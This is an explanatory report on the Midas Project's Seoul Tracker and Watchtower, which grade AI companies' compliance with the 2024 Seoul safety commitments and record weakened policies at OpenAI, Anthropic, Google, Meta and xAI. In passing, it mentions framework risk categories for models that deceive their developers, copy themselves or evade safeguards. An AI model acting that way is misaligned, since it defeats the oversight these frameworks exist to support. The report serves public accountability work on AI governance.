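# The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker and Watchtower: checking whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

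## What the companies promised in Seoul and who is checking

The Midas Project, a small nonprofit in the United States, keeps two public records of how AI companies treat their own safety promises. The Seoul Tracker grades companies on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Watchtower logs changes to companies' published policies, and cases in which the Midas Project believes a company broke one. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and no government or other body took on checking them.

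The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven are Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

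### The text of the commitments

Only one promise has a deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The original sixteen had almost nine months to do this, and the four that joined later had three days. The rest of the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, is mainly eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

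Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models:

- **I.** They assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations where appropriate.
- **II.** They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples.
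- **III.** They describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).
- **IV.** They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds.
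- **V.** They keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Outcome 2 is accountability, and has a single paragraph:

- **VI.** They adhere to I–V, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to do so.

Outcome 3 is transparency to outsiders, including governments:

- **VII.** They report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.
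- **VIII.** They explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The signatories also affirmed a looser set of good practices, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

Paragraph IV is the most demanding of the eight and the hardest to check from outside. Companies may continue developing and deploying "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and they make that assessment themselves. An outsider can see whether a framework contains a threshold and a procedure for stopping, but has much less evidence for judging whether the company interpreted its own test results correctly.

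The companies can also change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", but they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Taken literally, this lets a signatory weaken its framework and stay within the commitments, provided it announces and explains the change. An unannounced edit, meaning a change to a published policy that the company does not draw attention to, breaks this clause if it alters the company's approach, even when the new version is stricter.

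The definitions leave another loophole, because the commitments cover only "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A signatory whose models trail the leaders can argue that it has nothing to write a framework about. That argument is not conclusive, because in the opening paragraph of the commitments every signatory promises a framework by the Paris summit, with no exception for companies that are behind. The UK government's closing statement from Seoul, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, lists only one exception, for developers that had already published a framework.

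In the text, governments advise on thresholds and receive information too sensitive to publish. Nobody is assigned to read the frameworks when they arrive or to declare one late. The previous summit had already given some reason to worry about this. At Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology ministry told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

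### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. A framework is mainly a set of if-then rules. In a hypothetical example, a company runs a trial in which biology undergraduates plan the production of a known pathogen, some with its new model and some with only a search engine. If the group with the model does markedly better, the model has crossed a threshold. The company may then release it only if outside testers spend 500 hours trying to get such help past its filters and fail.

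Real thresholds tend to be vaguer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, revised December 2025) quotes one of Anthropic's, which is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Whether a model crosses such a threshold depends heavily on words like "significantly", and the company decides what they mean. OpenAI had two levels. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. Microsoft said it preferred qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the science is young. xAI and Magic relied more on benchmark scores, which are easier for an outsider to check but may be a poor proxy for real-world danger.

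According to METR, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Fewer addressed the harder promises. Nine contained thresholds based on a model's capabilities, the usual approach, though the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on risk estimates or other factors. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Cohere's framework set neither kind of condition.

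The other eight signatories appear in a separate METR index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The index shows who has published a document but does not grade the documents, and METR says that including one does not endorse its substance.

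### When the promise became law

Some of the largest developers are now legally required to follow their own frameworks under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026. Under the clause that METR quotes, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. This requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

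The statute attaches civil penalties to four kinds of failure by these developers:

- failing to publish a required document, or to send it to the state
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow the framework itself.

Penalties rise with the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Outsiders can only bring evidence to the attorney general or the public, as the Midas Project has since done in alleging that OpenAI broke the law.

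Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, a deadline the Seoul text did not set. But SB 53 does not specify how strict a framework has to be. The state holds each company to rules the company wrote, so one with precise thresholds runs more legal risk than one with vague thresholds. This gives companies an incentive to be vague, so outsiders have a reason to judge how good a framework is as well as whether the company follows it.

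### The Midas Project

The Midas Project says it was founded in early 2024. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, had worked at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. He adopted that movement's method of publicly pressing a company that lags behind its industry to catch up. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) launched the first such campaign in June 2024, against Cognition. The start-up was building autonomous coding agents and had told the public almost nothing about how it would assess their risks. Cognition responded by publishing an acceptable use policy, which fell well short of the campaign's demands.

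When raising money late in 2024, Johnston wrote on the Manifund page *The Midas Project* that the organisation did "not have a strong track record of success" on its main goal of changing how companies govern themselves. He was its only full-time employee, and it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. He also reported that some institutional funders found the work too adversarial to support. Nearly a year later, Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, described Johnston as the organisation's sole employee and quoted him saying it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. Most of the people in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers.

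Its best-known campaigns concern OpenAI. It and another advocacy group, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's governance and leadership. It also organised an open letter with seven questions for OpenAI about its plan to become a for-profit company. The letter received more than 10,000 signatures.

The Midas Project uses the Seoul Tracker to check the original sixteen signatories' documents against the same promise, under five headings, so that readers can compare companies. It uses Watchtower to follow each company over time, comparing its policy with earlier versions and its conduct with the policy. A company could do well in the Seoul Tracker for a thorough framework and still appear in Watchtower for quietly rewriting it, or for ignoring it when a new model was ready.

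The Midas Project campaigns against OpenAI, which raises the question of whether it can grade OpenAI fairly. Its funding gives OpenAI's rivals no obvious influence over it. On its donation page, it rules out direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and any gifts from their leadership. The policy does not mention investors, though, and one of its funders, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led the first major investment round in Anthropic, according to Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic is one of the sixteen companies that the Seoul Tracker covers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $31,000 for the Midas Project with Tallinn as the funder. Johnston called this grant the project's biggest from an institution so far. The same list recommends $204,000 for METR, again with Tallinn as funder, so METR's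 index is not a wholly separate check.

This suggests that any bias would appear as harsh findings on OpenAI and generous ones on Anthropic, though it doesn't show that anyone skewed a grade. The risk is smallest for findings on whether a company published a document by a certain date, since anyone can look that up, and larger for judgements of quality.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics, including the Midas Project. On 19 August a process server knocked at Johnston's home while he was travelling. According to Field, he then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the organisation and one for him personally. OpenAI asked for every source of the organisation's funding, with dates and amounts, and all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston says the demand extended to communications with journalists,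 lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits critical of the company received subpoenas.

The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against Elon Musk, who had sued to stop its conversion to a for-profit company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that they were meant to intimidate. He said the groups had seemed to oppose the restructuring and might have had Musk's backing. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury its critics in paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring. In these accounts, both sides link the subpoenas to the restructuring and the Musk case, and neither mentions the Seoul Tracker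 or Watchtower.

Kwon also found it suspicious that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that the organisation was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. Landymore reports both remarks in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. The exchange took place in October 2025, so the organisation would have formed in March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued at the end of February. But timing is weak evidence of funding, and Kwon's reported remarks include no stronger evidence. Johnston had also publicly criticised Musk's own AI company, xAI, as far worse run than OpenAI.

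Lawyers told Johnston that he did not have to hand over everything, and as of October 2025 he had not done so. When he tried to buy legal insurance for The Midas Project, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The organisation now publishes accusations against very large companies without that cover. It also has its own grievance against OpenAI, which is relevant when weighing its findings about the company from after August 2025.

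## How the Seoul Tracker grades the sixteen signatories

The Seoul Tracker gives each of the sixteen original signatories a verdict on whether it kept its promise and a letter grade for the quality of what it published. Johnston announced the tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the commitments fell due. Nine days later, the Midas Project reported that ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short and that none earned higher than a B-.

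### From five components to a verdict

The Midas Project says on its home page that the tracker "assesses progress across the five key components" of the pledge, but does not name them there. They are most likely the five paragraphs of Outcome 1. However, the last of these, on continued investment, would be hard to judge from a published document, so the Midas Project may have divided the text differently. Neither the home page nor the February announcement gives pass marks for the components or weights for combining them.

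The rule for reaching a verdict can be inferred from the announcement, where the Midas Project (2025) counted a company as falling short if it "failed to publicly fulfill every component". A company missing one component therefore cannot be rated "fulfilled", however good the rest of its framework is. All four companies rated partly fulfilled had published a framework, while the six rated unfulfilled had published none that dealt with severe risks. A company with strict but unpublished internal rules would also fail, which is fair because the signatories promised to publish.

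The letter grade adds a judgement of quality. Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. Most of the frameworks were new in February 2025, so there was little conduct to judge, and the grades must have been based mainly on the documents. The Midas Project found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. It credited several companies for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously and models that deceive their developers.

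### The February 2025 results

The table sets the verdicts beside a separate check by METR. In March 2025 METR looked for nine elements in each published framework:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards for deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests that draw out a model's full abilities
- a timetable for testing
- accountability
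- a procedure for updates.

The right-hand column adds up what METR found for each company.

| Company | Seoul Tracker verdict | Elements present, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fulfilled (B-, the highest grade) | 9 |
| G42 | Fulfilled | 9 |
| Google | Fulfilled | 9 |
| Microsoft | Fulfilled | 9 |
| OpenAI | Fulfilled | 9 |
| Amazon | Fulfilled | 8 |
| Meta | Partly fulfilled | 8 |
| Naver | Partly fulfilled | 5 |
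| xAI | Partly fulfilled | 5 |
| Cohere | Partly fulfilled | 3 |
| IBM | Unfulfilled | Not assessed |
| Samsung Electronics | Unfulfilled | Not assessed |
| Inflection AI | Unfulfilled | No framework |
| Mistral AI | Unfulfilled | No framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Unfulfilled | No framework |
| Zhipu | Unfulfilled | No framework |

Six companies received an F, presumably the six with an unfulfilled verdict, but the announcement names only Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten that fell short. METR's findings support the other names. The six companies with an unfulfilled verdict are exactly the original signatories missing from METR's list of published frameworks. Cohere and Naver, which the announcement does not mention, had larger gaps in their frameworks than any company with a fulfilled verdict.

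Meta's grade is harder to explain. METR found one element missing from each company's framework. Meta's had no timetable for testing, and Amazon's had no conditions for halting development. Amazon's gap looks at least as serious, because paragraph IV of the commitments covers development as well as deployment, yet Amazon passed and Meta did not. The Midas Project may have had a good reason, but outsiders cannot check it without the criteria.

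Even a yes-or-no check like METR's takes some judgement. By December 2025 METR credited Meta with all nine elements, although METR's index showed no revision of Meta's framework. The most likely explanation is that METR read the same document differently the second time.

The verdicts on IBM and Samsung are also debatable. METR noted in March 2025 that both had published "similar documents" in response to the commitments, though it did not count them among the twelve frameworks. The verdicts are defensible because neither IBM's summary of existing practices nor Samsung's on-device framework was clearly the promised framework for severe risks. Still, both companies received the same unfulfilled grade as four companies that had published nothing of the kind.

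### xAI's draft and its missed deadline

The case of xAI shows how little a partly fulfilled verdict can require. In February 2025 it published an eight-page draft. If the first four paragraphs of Outcome 1 are the test, the draft did roughly this well:

- On assessing risks, xAI named benchmarks for dangerous knowledge that it "intend[ed] to utilize" on its Grok models.
- On thresholds, it discussed numerical limits, but only as ones that "could be used".
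- On safeguards, METR found passages about protecting model weights and deployed models. The Midas Project objected that xAI had not explained how it would choose safeguards and put them in place, according to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, a news report from May 2025.
- On crossed thresholds, METR found no conditions for halting either deployment or development.

The draft also applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on any version of Grok already in use or in development. Gallagher later wrote in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the Midas Project's newsletter, that the draft "largely consisted of placeholders". By that description the verdict was generous, since Meta received the same one with a nearly complete framework.

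xAI had said it would publish a revised version by 10 May 2025. The date passed without one, and the Midas Project drew attention to this three days later, which led to press coverage such as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay. The fuller framework that xAI (2025) eventually published carries the date 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline and three after its own. Even that version describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

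### Promises with a way out

A company can also receive a fulfilled verdict for a weak promise. Google received one, although it wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta similarly promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

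Johnston objected to both. He wrote that a company with a disclaimer like Meta's might as well promise a million dollars to anyone who asks, since it has agreed to act only when it wants to. He doubted that documents with such clauses fulfilled a commitment at all, though he would have accepted them if the companies had labelled them statements of intent. Google's "fulfilled" verdict seems inconsistent with this objection. It makes sense if the tracker's components cover whether a company has described a safeguard, and a company loses marks in its letter grade for not committing to use it.

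Such clauses have serious arguments in their favor. No company can guarantee security that nobody yet knows how to build. Google also argued that some safeguards lose much of their value unless every leading developer adopts them. If one company withholds a dangerous capability but a rival sells it, people who want to misuse it will go to the rival, so the public is hardly safer.

Strict rules may also distort the testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a company has less reason to understate the dangers its tests find if it can acknowledge them and still release the model.

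These arguments support some kind of condition, but not the ones Meta and Google wrote. "Technically feasible" excuses a company from doing the impossible, while "commercially practicable" excuses it from doing what it finds too expensive. Google did not say which companies had to adopt similar protocols, how similar these had to be or who would decide. The words "may depend" also leave Google free not to adopt its own protocols even if every competitor adopts similar ones.

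Clauses of this kind can also weaken one another. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but they warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Something like this has since happened. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them conditional on competitors. These changes make Johnston's complaint about Google's clause look stronger than it did in February 2025.

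### How the results compare with other assessments

Later reviews mostly support the tracker's finding that four companies had published nothing. None of the four had a framework in METR's December 2025 index. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and it told Mistral to publish one. The one conflicting record is an earlier edition of the institute's index (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. Some entries in that edition came from companies' own survey answers, which may explain the discrepancy.

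Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks' quality. They scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Overall, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

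All six companies with a fulfilled verdict scored 34% or less. This does not contradict the verdict, because the scores depend heavily on using the nuclear industry as the benchmark, and the Seoul text doesn't require AI companies to match it. But unrealistic standards don't fully explain the low scores, since a company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 51%. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance (who decides, who checks and who can object), where it would score 75% against a median of 20%.

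The study also adds some detail to the Midas Project's complaint about vague thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues marked whether a commitment appeared in the text, and they acknowledge that this does not show how good the commitment is or whether the company acts on it.

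A study of earlier promises shows what the tracker would gain from publishing its criteria. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the White House had secured from 2023 onwards. It split these into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the commitments. The promise on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question described. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%.

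A reader who disagrees with one of those scores can find the question, check the evidence and work out a new total, which is impossible with a B- whose components are unknown. But some of the rubric's questions are easy to pass, such as whether a company advances AI safety research. This helps explain how OpenAI could score 83% on this rubric and no more than 34% from Stelling and colleagues.

Both Wang and colleagues and the Midas Project rely on what companies make public, so a low mark can reflect secrecy as well as inaction. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of their sixteen companies zero for protecting model weights, a subject companies have legitimate reasons to say little about. They also criticise the White House for applying the same promises to companies with very different businesses. The same criticism fits the Seoul commitments, which asked a phone maker and the developers of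 the most advanced models for the same document.

These comparisons also help show whether the Midas Project's campaigns against OpenAI, or its funding from an early Anthropic investor, skewed the grades. Anthropic's first place is not suspicious in itself, because Stelling and colleagues also ranked it first, and the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers gave its safety framework a B- in 2026, the best grade in that category and the same as the tracker's. OpenAI came first in the White House study, but that study covered different promises. The Midas Project also judged OpenAI to have fulfilled a commitment, though a group determined to discredit the company could have found a reason not to. This evidence doesn't rule out a bias of half a grade in either direction.

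### The grades since February 2025

Johnston said he planned to keep the tracker up to date as companies published or changed their frameworks, but there is little sign that he did. In March 2026, thirteen months after the deadline, the Midas Project's home page still introduced the tracker with the words "The deadline has now arrived". The project appears not to have announced any changes to the grades since February 2025.

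Since the Midas Project graded the companies in February 2025, OpenAI and Google have issued new versions of their frameworks, xAI has replaced its draft, and Anthropic has dropped the commitment to pause that was central to its policy at the time. According to METR's December 2025 review, xAI's newer framework includes conditions for halting deployment, which the draft had lacked. The grades are therefore a poor guide to any company's present policy, except perhaps for companies that still have none.

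No company appears to have responded publicly to its grade, although ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A company would have had trouble contesting its grade, because a letter grade without published criteria gives it little to act on or refute. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, told each company which criteria it had failed and how to meet them.

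## How Watchtower records changes to company policies

Companies have rewritten many of the documents that the Midas Project graded in February 2025, and Watchtower is where it records such changes.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

The basic method for catching a change is simple:

1. Save a dated copy of the page.
2. Save it again later and compare the two texts.
3. Discard differences in layout, navigation and spelling.
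4. Judge whether any remaining difference weakens a promise.

Software can do most of this. For example, ConductAtlas' *Recent policy changes*, a commercial feed separate from Watchtower, tracked 789 documents from 343 platforms in October 2026 and had detected 242 changes. ConductAtlas rates each change by severity and hides the minor ones unless a reader asks for them. It checks pages daily but may miss changes on pages it can't reach.

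Saved copies are a more reliable record of changes than the dates companies put on their pages. The page where Anthropic (2024) lists its voluntary commitments, for example, was edited at least once without a change to its date. One version is dated 19 November 2024 but includes a passage on the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use AI at work that the company launched in February 2025.

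Later versions of the same page show why changes are hard to judge. In the older version, Anthropic promised a model card, another name for a system card, "with each new model release". By August 2025, Anthropic (2025) had changed this to "each new model family release". The edit removed a contradiction without weakening the policy, because the older page also said, further down, that Anthropic only published cards for new families. Without that context, the edit can look like a weaker commitment, since a family can contain several models.

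Two other differences seem to loosen the terms. On the older page, Anthropic described a ban on using its products for "activities related to political campaigns or elections", while on the August 2025 page it mentioned only "disruptive and deceptive activities related to elections". Anthropic also stated on the older page that it did not, by default, train its models on anything users typed. By July 2026 it was instead telling customers that they could opt out of training. Anthropic had announced both changes in August 2025. A careful monitor would also check the full terms, since the page only summarises them.

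### What the Midas Project has explained about Watchtower

The Midas Project says on its home page that it checks whether companies follow their stated policies and industry norms, documents any "back-tracking", and publicly presses companies to correct it. It does not explain there or in Gallagher's newsletter article whether it uses software, how often it saves pages, how it decides that a change matters, or how it corrects mistakes. Neither source includes a start date for Watchtower or a full list of the companies and documents covered.

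Gallagher describes Watchtower as a dashboard for the "major AI companies" and gives examples from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each example links to a "full analysis" on Watchtower. Gallagher's summaries compare a company's written policy with what it did, and often include the company's explanation, so a Watchtower entry is probably more like a short essay than a copy of the policy with the changes marked.

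Two of these entries concern changes to policies, both at Anthropic. One is about the separate document Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, and the other about the removal of its pledge to pause. None of Gallagher's examples concerns usage terms.

Without a list of the documents Watchtower covers, readers can't tell whether a company with no entry changed nothing or changed a document the Midas Project wasn't watching. For the same reason, they can't use the number of entries to rank companies.

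### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

The best-documented change that the Midas Project has caught was less serious than it first looked. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including promises to test their systems before release, protect sensitive data and develop ways to watermark AI-generated content. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

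Anthropic gathered these and other promises on a single web page in November 2024. Swift (2024) reports in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the page covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months, and that Anthropic's policy chief presented it as a way to "walk the walk when you talk the talk".

Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website by early March 2025, which The Midas Project pointed out in a series of posts on X. The deleted promises included sharing information about managing AI risks and researching bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A separate White House pledge on sexual images made with AI remained. The timing looked suspicious because President Trump had revoked his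 predecessor's executive order on AI in January, and several technology companies had since removed language about diversity from their websites.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the posts. He wrote that the deletion "isn't a change in substance", that Anthropic was working on a fix and that it still followed the commitments. Anthropic did fix the page, and the version of 28 August 2025 lists the White House commitments fourth of eight.

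The July 2026 version is harder to interpret. Beside each practice, Anthropic names the related pledges, including newer ones such as the Trusted Tech Alliance, but it never names the 2023 White House commitments. Their absence does not suggest a second removal, because Anthropic didn't name them beside its practices in August 2025 either, when they were on the list at the end of the page.

Deleting the text could not have ended the promise, because Anthropic had made it to the White House and the public, and the web page only recorded it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in the version for a second group of companies that signed up that September, states that the companies intended their commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". On those terms, a company is not released from its commitments when a new president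 takes office or when it redesigns its website.

A change in conduct, such as an end to outside testing, would be better evidence that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments. In July 2026 the company still described testing by the British and American government institutes and by METR, rewards for people who report security flaws, and research on discriminatory outputs. Its own descriptions show that it has not disowned the substance of the commitments, but they are weaker evidence that it keeps them.

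The Midas Project was therefore right that the text had been removed, but nothing since then suggests that Anthropic dropped the promise. The posts were still useful, because Anthropic had created the page so that outsiders could follow its promises, and they can't do that if some are missing. Watchtower may not deserve the credit, though, since the press report cites the posts on X.

### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

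OpenAI announced a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. The new version dropped persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs or behaviour, which had been one of four risks that OpenAI would test for before release. OpenAI said it would handle manipulation through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by looking for misuse after release.

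There is a reasonable argument for this. OpenAI wanted the framework to focus on severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, such as a biological attack, and an influence campaign usually works slowly enough for someone to respond. But OpenAI also gave up a promise to measure a model's persuasive power before releasing it, and usage rules only stop the people it catches.

The new version also said that OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is stricter than Google's clause, under which adopting the safeguards "may depend" on other companies, because outsiders would learn that OpenAI had used it. But OpenAI would still judge whether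 it had met its own conditions, and a single competitor's release without comparable safeguards would be enough to start the process.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the rewrite. Some praised OpenAI for clearer risk categories and for paying more attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". By his account, OpenAI announced the rewrite openly but did not draw attention to this change, so readers would have had to compare the two full texts to find it.

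### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, long grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. ASL-3 was partly for models that could substantially help someone obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model with ASL-3 protections. It described the protections as a precaution because it had not established that the model needed them.

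Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had required protection against employees who tried to steal the model weights, but the new wording excluded employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic described the change as minor and called these employees "sophisticated insiders".

The change was minor if only a handful of employees had that access, but if most technical staff did, the standard no longer covered many of the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic did not disclose the number. The timing is troubling in either case, because Anthropic lowered the standard just before having to meet it. One purpose of publishing a policy is to let outsiders criticise it before the company has to act on it, and eight days left them almost no time to do so.

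The release also drew attention to an older change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4", the next danger level, "by the time we reach ASL-3". The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in the newsletter Obsolete that Anthropic had released Opus 4 without that definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close, and that these were still missing.

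Anthropic had discussed the dropped promise in a marked-up PDF, but hadn't flagged it in the main version history on the page that linked to the PDF. This disclosure arguably satisfies the Seoul text, which asks for public updates with reasons. A monitor who relied on Anthropic's own summary would have missed the change, but could have found it by comparing the full documents in October 2024, seven months before it mattered.

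Anthropic denied that it could change its commitments at any time. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. This process should prevent hasty or careless edits, but it does not stop the company from deliberately lowering a standard, and it gives the public no notice.

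### A separate document for California

Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 before it became law. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Watchtower has an entry on this. Comparing old and new versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy would not have revealed it, because the important change was which document the law applied to.

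Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with the framework, since Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. Anthropic says its voluntary policy sets out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from what regulators require.

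The compliance framework, though thinner in other ways, covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while the voluntary policy's thresholds currently cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. Companies also have a legal reason to keep the two documents separate. If a company faces penalties for breaking any promise in one document, it has good reason to put its more ambitious promises in another. Without that option, it might not make them at all.

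The arrangement still reduced what California could enforce, because Anthropic had chosen to be legally bound by the weaker of the two documents, which did not contain its pledge to pause.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic removed that pledge two months later, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The company had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, which Futurism called its core safety commitment. Watchtower also has an entry on this change.

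Anthropic's representatives gave two different reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". By this reasoning, if Anthropic stopped alone, it would fall behind and the overall danger would hardly change. Karnofsky's reason was that the old policy had pressured the company's own testers to find that a model was not dangerous.

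Karnofsky identifies a real problem, but dropping the pledge is only one solution. Anthropic could instead have let outside testers decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, since they would have less to lose from a pause. It has moved partway toward this, and now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop them. Outside reviewers examine these reports but do not decide whether Anthropic continues.

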